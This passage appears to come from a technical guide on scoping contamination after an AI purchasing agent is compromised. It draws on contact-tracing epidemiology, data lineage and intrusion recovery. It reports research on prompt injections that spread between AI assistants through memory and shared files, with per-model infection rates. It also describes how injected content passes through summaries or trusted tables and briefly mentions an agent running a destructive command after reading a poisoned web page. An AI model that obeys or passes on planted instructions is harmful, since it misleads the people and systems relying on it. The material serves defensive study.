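| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 38% | 60–80% | 1.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 47% | 77–97% | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 85% | 90–100% | 1.6 |
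| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 90–100% | 1.6 |

An assistant that read a contaminated file usually adopted its content, so the main limit on spread was how often assistants came across one. Once the instructions were in memory, they stayed there for as long as the researchers measured.

The spread was also very uneven. In the larger groups, 53% of affected assistants affected no others, while the most active 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Using the pooled values from these runs (*R* of about 1.7 and *k* of about 0.8), Endo and colleagues' formula estimates that a source found by backward tracing would have affected nearly five assistants on average. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 runs, but it suggests that backward tracing would be useful among agents too.

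One file in the DeepSeek runs infected 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections in its group. Clearing an assistant's memory does not help for long while such a file is still circulating, as with a poisoned document in a shared store. In another run, one chain of infection produced no new cases for 23 steps and then infected five more assistants, so a week without new infections is weak evidence that the spread has ended.

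The percentages in the table are probably higher than an ordinary incident would produce. The researchers tuned the instructions separately for each model, which took 4,002 development jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They also gave the attacker an outside service that put a fresh copy of the instructions into each new file. When assistants had to reproduce the text from memory, it degraded with every hop. An operator can remove the attacker's outside help by blocking connections to unknown services.

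Papadopoulos and colleagues found larger differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a capable model is not necessarily a safe contact. Some of their ideas kept spreading over ten hops as the content drifted from the original, so a search for the original wording would miss the later copies. The same methods did not spread ideas successfully when the agents communicated through a simulated social network. The researchers also examined real activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts, none very successful. They call the risk real but currently limited, which fits the available evidence.

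Two works from 2024 began this line of research. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, Morris II spread through email assistants that automatically index incoming mail and retrieve it when writing new messages. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits Morris II with showing that such spread is feasible. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari let agents message one another directly. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), one compromised agent infected others in turn, and the spread followed epidemiological patterns.

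All of these experiments used content that included an instruction to pass it on. The false account number came with no such instruction and spreads only when somebody needs to pay that supplier. The purchasing company should therefore estimate its attack rate from its own checks, not from the 69 to 100% in the table. If it finds that the original email did contain instructions to copy them into other documents, the experimental rates become much more relevant.

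### Lost records

Public Health England (PHE, 2020) announced in October 2020 that it had left 15,841 COVID-19 cases out of the daily figures for 25 September to 2 October. The patients had received their test results as normal, but the cases had not reached contact tracers. Fetzer and Graeber, in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, attribute the error to an Excel spreadsheet that reached its row limit and cut off the remaining records, about 15 to 20% of all cases in that period.

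Economists treated this as a natural experiment because a technical fault, not anything about the patients, determined which records went missing. Fetzer and Graeber compared areas of England that the error had affected to different degrees. *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) gives their early estimate as up to a third more infections and 30 to 40% more deaths.

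Findlater and colleagues then followed the individual case records and found a much smaller effect. Tracing took six days for the delayed cases and three days for other cases at the time. The attack rate among the contacts of those patients' contacts, outside the household, was 7.9% in the delayed group and 5.9% in the other. Hospital admissions and deaths did not differ significantly, though deaths were so rare that the study could have missed a small difference in them.

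Individual records include only the contacts that patients named, so they omit infections among strangers and may miss large clusters. Comparisons between areas include those infections, but they can also pick up other local differences. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a review of 13 British studies of contact tracing, rates the overall evidence as inconclusive. The error therefore delayed tracing and probably caused some extra infections, but the number is uncertain.

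An operator can prevent the same error by having staff compare the number of log entries sent with the number received whenever they move logs between systems. An export with exactly 1,048,576 rows, the limit of a current Excel sheet, is almost certainly missing its last entries.

### Contacts nobody listed

Early in the pandemic, Keeling, Hollingsworth and Read (2020), in *Efficacy of contact tracing for the containment of the 2019 novel coronavirus*, predicted that under effective tracing fewer than one case in six would cause infections that tracers missed. Tracing was much less effective in practice. *Key performance indicators of COVID-19 contact tracing in Belgium* reports that only 19.1% of confirmed cases already knew that tracers had identified them as contacts. The two figures measure different things, but the Belgian one implies that tracers had not listed most infected people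 as contacts or had not reached them in time.

People cannot name all of their contacts. *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing* (Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues, 2021) used data from Norway's first tracing app to estimate that manual tracing could not have identified at least 11% of the close contacts the app found. These contacts may have been strangers on a bus.

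Agents can also have unlisted contacts. Wu and colleagues examined public software for testing agents and found that supposedly separate test runs could sometimes reach each other. In one widely used set-up, they started two isolated environments with the default settings, and the second could read the first's data over a shared internal network. The purchasing agent's contact list should therefore include every program that shares its network or can access the same folders, even if the agent never exchanged messages with it.

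### Tracing that comes too late

*The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing* summarises a model by Kretzschmar and colleagues in which *R* started at 1.2 under physical distancing. Perfect tracing with no delay lowered it to 0.8. If people waited three days or longer for a test, even perfect tracing could not bring *R* below 1. *Successful contact tracing systems for COVID-19 rely on effective quarantine and isolation* found that tracing has almost no effect if it takes more than five days on average, whatever share of contacts it reaches.

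For some diseases, tracing is too slow from the start. WHO (2026) advises against it for influenza, except for the first cases of a new strain, because each infection leads to the next so quickly. An agent can be faster still, because it may read a message and pass on its content within seconds.

The company therefore can't rely on moving faster than bad content spreads between agents. It should first stop the two other agents from making payments or writing to the shared store, and then examine them. Blocking only these actions is less disruptive than switching both agents off. WHO uses the term "test to release" for ending a contact's quarantine early after a negative test. The company can similarly restore each agent's permissions once its memory and recent outputs have passed a check.

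### Too many alerts

Britain's NHS COVID-19 app used Bluetooth signals to estimate who had been near an infected user. In the summer of 2021, it sent isolation alerts to so many people that newspapers called it a "pingdemic", and many users doubted that the alerts meant anything.

The alerts did help identify risky contacts. *A methodology for evaluating digital contact tracing apps* gives a true positive ratio of 69% and a false positive ratio of 45%, so a risky contact was about one and a half times as likely to trigger an alert as a harmless one. The app's risk scores were more useful than the alerts alone, because people with higher scores were more likely to test positive later. *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions* cites estimates that the app prevented 284,000 or 594,000 cases in the last three months of 2020, depending on the method, with wide margins around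 both.

The app's larger weakness was that it missed most contacts. It could record a meeting only if both people used it, and with 28% of the population taking part, that was true of about 8% of meetings (0.28²). After allowing for missed signals and users who ignored the advice, the app detected only 4.3% of risky contacts. Lot codes for an agent's outputs have the same weakness. If 60% of a company's systems keep the code and the systems are connected at random, only about 36% of links will have it at both ends.

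The purchasing company should tell each of the 35 recipients which items they received and how urgent those items are, and give the false account number to everyone who can approve a payment. It could warn all 2,000 employees within minutes, but almost none of them would have anything to check, and they might ignore the next warning.

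## Tracing through databases and pipelines: data lineage

Staff can ask a buyer what she did with a bad summary, but much of the later processing of a false account number is done by scheduled jobs that nobody watches. Suppose that on day 19 one of the two other agents copied the number from a message into the company's supplier table. The jobs read that table every night to prepare payment files, spending reports and a list of preferred suppliers, so by the end of day 30 they have read the false number 12 times.

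Data lineage can show which results came from the supplier table. But most lineage tools return everything that might have changed, which is usually far more than what did change. They also can't follow data once it leaves the systems they cover.

### Tables, columns and rows

Lineage can link whole tables, single columns or single rows, and the choice makes a great difference to the size of a trace. In this example the supplier table has 3,000 rows, one of which is false:

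| Level | What one link records | What a forward trace returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table | The payment job reads the supplier table | 14 tables with 400,000 rows |
| Column | The payee's account comes from the bank account column | 6 columns in 4 tables, with 90,000 rows |
| Row | Payment 8812 used this supplier's row | 9 rows |

Row-level lineage is the most useful kind for an investigation, but few companies are likely to have it. *LINEAGEX* (Zhang, Miao and Wang, 2025) describes the two usual ways to get it. Systems such as ProvSQL and Perm extend the database engine, while others rewrite every query so that it also stores its sources. Both add overhead, and a company that only wants to know which reports use which columns has little reason to accept it.

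The purchasing company can still get close to row-level tracing by using column lineage to find the four tables, then searching them for the supplier's identifier. This doesn't work for totals. If the agent had also entered a false price, a monthly total across 200 suppliers would be wrong but would contain no identifier to search for.

### Collecting the links

Parsing queries is the method that takes the least work. Most databases take instructions in a language called SQL, and a parser can work out from a query's text which columns feed which others, without running the query. Zhang and colleagues' tool, LineageX, needs only a log of past queries, so a company that never collected lineage can still start on day 30 if it kept the log.

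Another method records links while the jobs run. OpenLineage's *Object Model*, part of an open standard for lineage events, uses three terms. A *job* is a defined piece of work, such as the nightly payment script. A *run* is one execution of that job. A *dataset* is what the job reads or writes, usually a database table or an object in cloud storage. When a run starts, and again when it finishes, the software sends an event with the run's identifier, the time, and the inputs and outputs known so far. Another program then joins the events into a graph.

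In a small worked example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes a table called heart_raw through four stages, one of which fills in missing values. A script draws the graph entirely from the events. The graph shows that the final table, heart_clean, passed through the stage that fills in missing values. Anyone who looked only at the final table would not know that six of its values were never observed.

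Each run has a timestamp, so the purchasing company can rule out every payment run before day 19. But OpenLineage normally treats a whole table as one dataset, so the events do not show which rows a run used. Optional fields can record the table's version, which part of it a job read, and whether the job overwrote it. These fields are useful in an investigation, so whether the company's tools fill them in is worth checking in advance.

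The events can also produce false links. If a job reads ten tables and writes six, a program that has only the lists of inputs and outputs may connect every input to every output, which makes 60 links even if only eight are real. OpenLineage has a newer optional field for the job's actual links, and programs that receive it should not add the other combinations.

Databases also keep a transaction log for crash recovery. The log records exactly which rows changed and when, but usually not what each transaction read. It can show that a payment row changed at 02:00 on day 20, but not that the payment job had just read the false account number. To find out what was read, the company has to combine the log with the text of the queries or with run events.

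Some tools now collect similar links for agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, has a "blast-radius" query that finds everything downstream of an item. It also separates the runs that wrote a memory entry from those that read it.

### What an impact analysis returns

An *impact analysis* starts from a table or column and lists everything downstream. Zhang and colleagues work through one for an online shop that wants to edit the page column in its table of website visits. Three views (saved queries that behave like tables) depend on it:

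- *webinfo* combines customers with their website visits in 2022.
- *webact* keeps only the rows that appear in both webinfo and the original table of visits.
- *info* combines customers and their orders with webact.

Editing a page value can affect 12 columns across the three views: one in webinfo, all four in webact and all seven in info. Only one column in each view contains a copy of the value. The other columns are affected because an edit can stop a row from matching, which removes the whole row from webact. The corresponding row of info then disappears too, including the customer's name and age, which have nothing to do with web pages.

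GPT-4o, an older language model that Zhang and colleagues tried on the same task, found the three columns that receive the value but missed columns that only depend on it. SQLLineage, an existing parser, gave webact four columns that do not belong there and lost the links into info because that query selects all columns without naming them.

Indirect effects like these can hide contamination from a text search. Suppose the company's list of preferred suppliers includes only those with a domestic bank account. If the false account is abroad, the supplier is dropped from the list. Searching the list for the false account number then finds nothing, even though that number is why the supplier is missing.

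The edit may not change all 12 columns. Zhang and colleagues include an input column if changing it could change the output, regardless of which rows the tables contain. If the edited visit took place in 2021, webinfo excludes it and the edit affects none of the three views. An impact analysis therefore gives a responder a list of places to check. Counting every column on that list as damaged would repeat the mistake of counting all 2,000 employees within the agent's reach.

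The best recent measurement of such links comes from *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that look for the causes of data errors. *DataTrace* checked its column lineage by changing one source column at a time, rerunning the real queries and observing which output columns changed. Across 13 projects, the parser had found 904 of the 958 links through which values pass (94.4%) and had reported no false ones.

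But the parser missed all 225 influences of another kind, in which a column decides which rows a query matches or groups together. If the agent assigned an invoice to the wrong supplier, for example, the spending totals of both suppliers would be wrong even though no total is calculated from a supplier's name. The omission was by design, and table-level links still covered these influences, but for a responder they are misses. Counting them lowers the share of links found to 904 out of 1,183, or about 76%.

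The company should find out whether its tool follows only copied and calculated values or also the columns used to match and filter rows. If it follows only values, staff should use the table-level trace to set the outer boundary of the investigation, and can use the column-level trace to decide what to check first.

### Following contamination in order

A lineage graph without times cannot distinguish a job that read the supplier table on day 18 from one that read it on day 20. Ammann, Jajodia and Liu developed a method for databases that uses the order of events, and Luenam and Liu, in *ODAM*, built it for a commercial database. It starts from transactions (groups of reads and writes that the database treats as one unit) that a detector has reported as malicious. It then finds the damage they did, including damage that passed through innocent transactions. In outline, the assessment works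 like this, with "job" in place of "transaction":

1. List the known malicious jobs and start an empty list of dirty items.
2. Read the log forward from the first malicious job, in the order in which the jobs took effect.
3. If a job is malicious, add everything it wrote to the dirty list.
4. If any other job read at least one dirty item, mark the job as affected and add everything it wrote to the dirty list.
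5. If a job read only clean items or nothing at all, whatever it wrote is clean. Remove those items from the dirty list if they are on it.
6. At the end of the log, repair the items that are still dirty and redo the affected jobs where their results are still needed.

Here is the method applied to five jobs and five tables, A to E, where job 1 is the compromised agent:

| Job | Reads | Writes | Verdict on the job | Dirty tables afterwards |
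| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | A | Malicious | A |
| 2 | A | B | Affected | A, B |
| 3 | C | D | Sound | A, B |
| 4 | B and D | E | Affected | A, B, E |
| 5 | Nothing | A | Sound | B, E |

B and E are contaminated at the end. D is clean, even though job 4 combined it with bad data, because contamination does not flow backward from E to D. A is clean again because job 5 replaced its contents without using the old ones, perhaps with a fresh file from the suppliers.

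If staff inspected only A's current contents, they would find nothing wrong and might close the case with B and E still in use. A's history also matters because anyone who read A between jobs 1 and 5 was exposed. If a job 6 now reads A and writes a new table F, F is clean, but a graph without timestamps would still place it downstream of the agent.

Job 5 cleans A only if it ignores the old contents. A job that raises every price in A by 2% reads the old prices first, so A stays dirty. If job 5 replaces the rows for only half the suppliers, the other half stay dirty too. The method therefore works better on rows than on whole tables, and staff need to check a log entry that says a job "overwrote" a table before they rely on it.

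Nightly jobs can also remove contamination without anyone noticing. If job 2 rebuilds B from scratch after job 5, B becomes clean, and so does E the next time job 4 rebuilds it. Any reports that employees downloaded in the meantime stay contaminated.

The fourth step is deliberately cautious. It marks E as dirty even if job 4 used only the sound parts of B, so the mark means only that E could be affected. Because ODAM runs while the database is in use, new transactions can read dirty data during the assessment. It would be safer for the purchasing company to pause the payment jobs before it starts reading the log.

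### Tracing whole computers

Security researchers have applied the same reasoning to entire computers, with files and running programs in place of tables and jobs. An early tool, BackTracker, traced a suspicious file back through the log of reads, writes and program launches to find how an attacker got in. King, Mao and colleagues extended this backward tracing to several machines in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*.

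*The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) adds a forward trace. Taser first traces a suspicious file back to the source of the attack, and an administrator confirms which connection or program was responsible. Taser then goes forward through the log, marking as tainted any program that reads a tainted file and any file that program writes afterwards. Finally, it undoes the tainted changes and keeps the rest.

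These rules quickly taint too much because many programs read the same shared files. If an attacker edits the password file, every later login reads it and becomes tainted. Taser therefore offers more lenient policies that ignore some kinds of links, and a *white list* of files that do not pass on taint. Goel and colleagues tested the policies on six staged incidents while simulated users worked on the same machine. The table gives some results for recovery one week after the incident. "False" means legitimate changes that the system would undo, and "missed" means attacker changes that it would leave in place.

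| Incident | Changes to undo | Restore everything from a snapshot | Strictest policy tested | Ignore links through file names and attributes | Ignore links through file contents too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illegal files stored | 507 | 4,154 false | 7 false | 2 missed | 2 missed |
| Database altered | 3 | 2,557 false | None | None | 2 missed |
| Weak password guessed | 39 | 4,982 false | 11 false | 11 false | None |

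Every policy preserves far more work than restoring a snapshot, but none is best in every row. The first incident also shows the danger of the white list. Goel and colleagues added the password files to it because those files had caused many false links. A week later, two lenient policies missed the attacker's second login, which they would have caught without that change. An investigator who removes a noisy link from a trace should ask whether the attacker could have used it.

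The database figures understate how much legitimate work Taser lost. Taser restored the database files to their state before the attacker's second login, but could not recover the legitimate updates that other people had made to the same files afterwards. Goel and colleagues did not count those updates as false positives. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) did count them in a later comparison.

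Kim and colleagues' system, Retro, reruns the work that an attack may have affected. The administrator names the offending action, and Retro restores earlier versions of the files that action changed. It then checks each later action that used those files, and skips the action if the part it used is the same as before. Otherwise, Retro reruns the action with the corrected input and checks whatever used the result.

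The comparison before each rerun can save a lot of work. In one real attack, an intruder changed the administrator's password. Without the comparison, Retro would have repaired 430 processes (running programs) and 274 files. With it, Retro repaired one process and four files, because the other logins had read the password file but not the changed entry. When the attacker replaced the login program itself, Retro had to deal with 530 processes and 303 files with or without the comparison, because every login had used the bad program.

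Retro repaired all six of Taser's incidents with no false or missed changes. Of ten incidents in all, six needed no help from a person, two needed someone to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two needed someone to redo work by hand. These are good results for a prototype, although its developers designed two of the ten attacks.

The purchasing company could use the same idea on its nightly jobs. In the five-job example, it would restore A to its state before job 1 and rerun job 2. If the new B is identical to the old one, B was never contaminated, and the company does not need to rerun job 4. If B differs, the differences show which rows are wrong. Rerunning can therefore show whether a table *was* affected, whereas lineage alone shows only that it could have been.

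A rerun needs the old inputs and must behave as it did the first time. When Kim and colleagues removed an attacker's account and reran the creation of a later, legitimate account, the system gave that account a different number, so they had to add a special rule to keep the original one. Jobs that call a language model, covered in the next section, vary much more between runs. Retro also cannot recall a payment or an email, so it prompts a person to deal with effects outside the machine.

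Recording enough detail for this with Retro slowed programs by 35 to 127% and produced 4 to 150 GB of logs a day, depending on the work. Kim and colleagues estimated that a 2 TB disk could hold a year of history for a conference website at the lower rate. At 150 GB a day, the same disk would fill in about 13 days, less than the purchasing company's 18-day window.

### When everything depends on everything

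A program that runs for weeks reads thousands of inputs and writes thousands of outputs. If the log records only which program read or wrote each item, every output appears to depend on every earlier input. Researchers call this *dependency explosion*, and it can make even a complete log almost useless for working out how far a compromise spread.

*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, by Lee, Zhang and Xu, describes a staged attack in which a user read 14 emails and visited 11 websites in 29 minutes. The user clicked a malicious link in one of the emails and downloaded a trojan. The ordinary log connected the browser to more than 200 sources, any of which could have supplied the trojan. Timestamps did not help identify the source, because the connection closest in time to the download was a harmless one to Google.

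Their system, BEEP, divides a program's work into *units*. Most long-running programs repeat a loop in which they take one request, handle it and wait for the next. All 94 such programs that Lee and colleagues examined had this structure. BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a separate unit and also records when one unit hands work to another. The difference was large in both directions:

| Trace | Ordinary log | With BEEP |
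| --- | --- | --- |
| Backward from the trojan | 51 processes, 15 files, 251 connections | 10 processes, 2 files, 6 connections |
| Forward from a different attack | 348 processes, 512 files | 4 processes, 1 file |
| Backward from 100 randomly chosen files, average | 95 processes, 188 files, 201 connections | 7 processes, 18 files, 11 connections |

In the forward trace, the explosion came from one file that stores a user's past commands. The attacker had edited it, and every later session read it at startup, so everything the user did afterwards appeared contaminated, though most of it had nothing to do with the file's contents. BEEP added less than 1.4% to running time and about 12% to the size of the log on average.

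Taser divided a server's work more simply, by starting a new interval whenever the server switched to a different connection. In the incident with the guessed password, treating each server process as one long interval instead raised the number of false changes after a week from 11 to 701 under the strictest policy. But badly placed boundaries also break real links. When Lee and colleagues applied Taser's division to their browser attack, the trace no longer reached the malicious email, because one part of the browser had read the page and another had saved the file.

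BEEP has to identify the units and their links from trial runs, so it can miss a kind of link that never occurred in those runs. *MPI*, a later system, doesn't need this training because people mark the high-level tasks in the program's code.

An agent that keeps one session open for 18 days has the same problem as the browser: anything it read on day 13 might have shaped what it wrote on day 30. Its operator can easily avoid this by starting a fresh context for each task, as long as each run's lot code also links to the notes that run loaded from memory. Without those links, the operator can't see how the false account number passed from one run to another.

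### Where the links are missing

When a lineage graph has a gap, the trace stops there just as it would at the true end of the contamination. *Relational Database Data Lineage Ontology* (2026) calls such gaps "broken lineage" and attributes them to complex transformations, temporary tables and undocumented pipelines. The paper proposes using machine learning to find the missing links, but investigators still need to check the predicted links and can't assume a table is uncontaminated just because no link to it was predicted.

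Parsers often miss queries that a program builds while it runs. If a script assembles a table's name from the current date, a parser that reads the script finds only a placeholder for the name. The database's query log contains the finished query, so the company should parse that log as well as the code.

Work that passes through several tools is harder to trace. Zhao (2025) points out in *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* that each software library tends to represent lineage in a way specific to its own kind of data, so links often end where one library hands over to another. Zhao proposes a shared representation, but it is still a research vision. Language models can also propose links by reading scripts that mix programming languages, and *Schema Lineage Extraction at Scale* (2025) tested eight models on scripts of three levels of difficulty. These links are also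 inferences, so a responder should give them less weight than links that the software recorded.

Some tasks send events that contain almost no information. Airflow, a widely used scheduler for data jobs, relies on a separate piece of software called an extractor to interpret each type of task. According to documentation hosted by Tessl, a task without an extractor produces only basic details such as its name and type. Airflow labels these tasks as unknown, so staff can search for the label and examine each one by hand. But a script run outside the scheduler may send no event at all.

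If the company draws its graph from the code as it stands on day 30, it will also miss a job that a developer deleted on day 25, even though that job copied the false account number every night until then. The company can avoid this by using the version of the code that was in force on each day, or the run events if there are any. It can then check for gaps by listing every query that has read the supplier table since day 19 and confirming that each has a corresponding link in the graph.

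The graph doesn't track data through exports, spreadsheets or manual copies. The database may have a record that an employee downloaded all 3,000 supplier rows on day 21, but only the employee can say where the file went. The problem is more serious when the data is loaded back into the database. Suppose the employee corrects some addresses in the spreadsheet on day 24 and uses it to replace the supplier table. The log shows a job that replaced the table without reading any dirty item, just like job 5, so the damage-assessment method would mark the table clean even though it still contains the false account number from the export. Before accepting that an import has cleaned a table, staff should find out where the imported file came from.

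## Judging whether bad content passed through another model

It is easy to check whether a database row contains the false account number, but harder to tell whether a language model that read a bad document carried its content into something new. Suppose one of the two other agents writes a weekly supplier review for the buying staff. On day 20 it read 30 documents, including the bad summary from day 18, and wrote a two-page review. The review contains no account number, no run identifier and no sentence from the summary. But it mentions that the supplier recently changed its payment details, and it recommends paying that supplier's invoices early. A search for the false number would miss this review, but a buyer who has read it will be less surprised by a new account number.

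The review was certainly exposed to bad content, and the company has to judge whether it is also contaminated. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, distinguish two ways bad content can get through a model. It can reappear in the output, perhaps in completely different words. It can also change what the agent does without leaving any text behind, as when a poisoned search result makes an agent send its findings to an attacker's address instead of to the next program. Comparing the bad content with the output helps detect rewording, but it doesn't help when only a decision has changed.

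### Marking everything written with bad content in view

The most cautious rule counts anything a model writes as tainted, regardless of its wording, if the model had tainted content in its context at the time. Taser treats programs the same way.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a system that uses this rule to block risky actions while an agent is running. In its simplest form, Fides labels each message in the agent's history as trusted or untrusted. It labels the model's response trusted only if everything in the context is trusted, because nobody can tell precisely which parts the model used. After an agent has read one untrusted email, everything it writes is therefore untrusted until it starts with a fresh context. Costa and colleagues call the rule "sound" but say it "may be overly conservative".

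Fides reduces the problem by keeping untrusted text out of the agent's context. If a user asks the agent to forward three emails to a colleague, the agent handles them as a named variable and never reads them. The message it sends is tainted, but its choice of recipient is not. When the agent needs something from the text, a separate model with no tools reads it and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, which leaves very little room for an attacker's instructions. Fides's formal guarantee covers data that flows directly from one item to another, but not indirect influence through the agent's choice of tools. *SPA* (2026) also marks any step the agent takes only because of what untrusted data contained.

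CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. Another model, which has no tools, extracts facts from emails and documents. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Instructions hidden in an email can't change the plan, but they can change a value, such as the account number in a payment. The source tag would then show that the number came from that email, which the purchasing agent's trace entry for day 18 doesn't show.

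Most companies' agents don't run under such a system, so responders have to apply the rule afterwards, using logs of what each context contained. The trouble is how much it marks. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured this for a related task, in which an agent has to erase everything it derived from messages that a user wants forgotten. If a share *p* of all sources is bad, and *f* sources lie behind an item directly or through earlier summaries, the chance that the rule marks the item is about

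1 − (1 − *p*)^*f*

| Sources behind one item | Items marked if 1% of sources are bad | Items marked if 5% are bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4% | 19% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% |
| 200 | 87% | Almost all |

The formula assumes that bad sources are scattered at random, but it fitted the measurements well. In the largest test, the agent summarised whole conversations and consulted its earlier summaries, so each memory drew on an average of 181.5 messages. Forgetting 1% of the messages required erasing 73.0% of the memories. The figure was 3.8% when the agent wrote its notes from four messages at a time and did not reread old ones.

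Most of the growth comes from summaries of summaries. The weekly review has only 30 direct sources, but if the agent also reads last week's review, the new review inherits that review's sources, and after a few weeks the rule marks nearly every review. The same dependency explosion occurs in long-running programs, where the process plays the role that the agent's context plays here.

A narrower rule erases much less but sometimes misses things. Ameur and colleagues also tried counting only the three items in the context closest in meaning to the new memory. To remove 35 planted secrets, such as door codes, the broad rule erased 526 stored objects and the narrow rule erased 56. The narrow rule never left an exact code behind, but for three of the 35 secrets it left a memory that still mentioned the subject. With a larger model summarising more conversations, it left such a memory for 13 of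 71.

Even the broad rule can miss contaminated items. Ameur and colleagues point out that it can't handle information that other sources also carry. If the attacker sent the false account number in two emails and the company knows of only one, items that drew on the other will look clean. The rule also depends on a complete record of each context.

### Following each argument to its source

Software can record where each value came from, a middle option between marking the whole context and guessing from similarity. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) does this for every argument that an agent passes to a tool. It records which earlier tool calls supplied the value, or whether it came from the user's request, and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. These links form a more detailed provenance graph than one built from whole contexts.

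Agent-Sentry uses the graph to calculate an *untrusted hop depth* for each argument. A value from the user's request or a trusted internal source has a depth of 0. A value from an untrusted source has a depth one greater than the greatest depth among the arguments the agent used to fetch it. Suppose an incoming email names a file in a folder that outsiders can write to, and the agent opens the file and takes an account number from it. The email has a depth of 1, so the file name does too, and the account number has a depth of 2. Sequeira and Iqbal treat a depth of 2 or more as the signature of an injection laundered through several sources.

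If an argument's stated source matches nothing in the record, Agent-Sentry labels it unknown and treats it as hostile. Responders should do the same with payments and stored notes, because otherwise the least documented items would be the easiest to clear.

The depth measure is unreliable after a compromise because depth falls back to 0 whenever a value comes from a source the operator has classified as trusted. The company's supplier table would normally be in that class, but it has contained the false account number since day 19. Before using such a graph to scope an incident, the company should reclassify every system the compromised agent or the two other agents wrote to during the window, and recalculate the depths.

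Agent-Sentry also depends on the agent to report its own sources, and these declared links are the weakest type. To compensate, it searches the raw text of earlier untrusted documents for the value. If an agent claims that the user supplied an account number that actually appears in an email, the search exposes the mismatch, but it would miss a reworded claim.

On a benchmark of 5,380 recorded runs, the best version blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs. Most decisions took a few milliseconds. When Sequeira and Iqbal tested the same version on tasks from two older benchmarks that it had not been trained on, it allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks on those tasks but allowed only 31.0% of legitimate runs and took about six times as long. These figures measure how well the systems stop bad actions as they happen. Sequeira and Iqbal exclude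 attacks that only cause an agent to write a wrong summary, since there is no action to block. The weekly review is such a case, so judging it requires reading the text.

### Matching sentences and claims

Simple text comparison works badly on what language models write. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared 71 sentences from a model's answers with the web pages behind them. Two measures of shared wording commonly used to detect plagiarism and duplicates fell far below their usual thresholds for nearly all the sentences.

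For each sentence in the output, their own method searches every input document for the stretch of words closest in meaning, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). It then attributes the sentence to the document with the closest match. The method also gives a confidence score and assigns whatever remains to the model's own knowledge. It needs no access to the inside of the model and runs alongside the agent without slowing it down.

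The closest match came from the right kind of source (the user's request, a web page or the model's own knowledge) for 66 to 79% of sentences, depending on which model had written them. In longer sessions, it did so for 55 to 63%. Identifying which of 30 similar supplier documents a sentence came from is much harder, so accuracy on the weekly review could be considerably lower. The analysis took one to 15 seconds per answer on one graphics processor. The largest job, with 70 sentences and 41 documents, took nearly three minutes on an ordinary processor.

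Hou and colleagues also demonstrate the tool on an incident in which an agent ran a destructive command. An investigator clicks on the offending sentence, and the tool traces it to a fragment of a poisoned web page. This shows how an investigator would use the tool, but one demonstration cannot establish an error rate. The 71 test sentences were all in Chinese, and an AI model helped to label them. Hou and colleagues have not yet tested the tool against an attacker who words text to avoid a match, and they do not say whether it can detect an injection that has passed through a summary. For now, such a tool is better for choosing what to read first than for ruling out contamination.

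Cai and colleagues' NeuroTaint is closer to what a responder needs, because it examines finished runs and covers changed decisions as well as text. It looks for several kinds of evidence, starting with the cheapest. They tested it on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Tainted content influenced the final action in half of them:

| How the content got through | How NeuroTaint looks for it | Cases | Found |
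| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy | A unique marker that it added to the source beforehand | 15 | 15 |
| Partial copy | Shared sequences of characters | 45 | 45 |
| Reworded | Similar meaning | 85 | 75 |
| Small passage in a long document | Similar meaning, one piece of the document at a time | 15 | 15 |
| Changed decision only | A model judges whether the agent would have acted the same without the source | 40 | 37 |

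NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 real cases and raised 16 false alarms among the other 200. Fides, which Cai and colleagues used for comparison, missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms, partly because it treats any path from an untrusted source to an action as evidence. NeuroTaint added a quarter of a second per step on average. It stores taint labels with each memory entry so that it can recognise the source in a later session.

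Suppose the two other agents wrote 300 items with a suspect document in context, and 15 of them are contaminated. Reading all 300 would take 75 hours. If NeuroTaint's error rates carried over, it would flag 14 of the 15, along with about 23 clean items, and reading those 37 would take about nine hours. However, the rates come from a benchmark that the tool's own developers built, and most of the misses involved repeated rewording or delayed reuse from memory, which are common several hops from the source. A company that added no markers before the incident also can't use the exact-copy test.

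*Claim matching* starts with a list of every false statement staff have found in the agent's outputs, such as "the supplier has changed banks". A person or a model then decides whether each exposed item states, implies, contradicts or does not mention each claim. Twelve claims and 300 items make 3,600 comparisons, which a model can do with little compute, and a person can review the matches. The test works after any number of hops because it does not need the original wording or a record of the path.

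A match doesn't show where the claim came from, but a false statement needs correcting whatever its source. The more serious weakness is that staff can only list falsehoods they know about, and checking against the list can't detect omissions. If the bad summary caused the review to leave out a cheaper competitor, every sentence in the review may still be true.

### Rerunning the task without the suspect document

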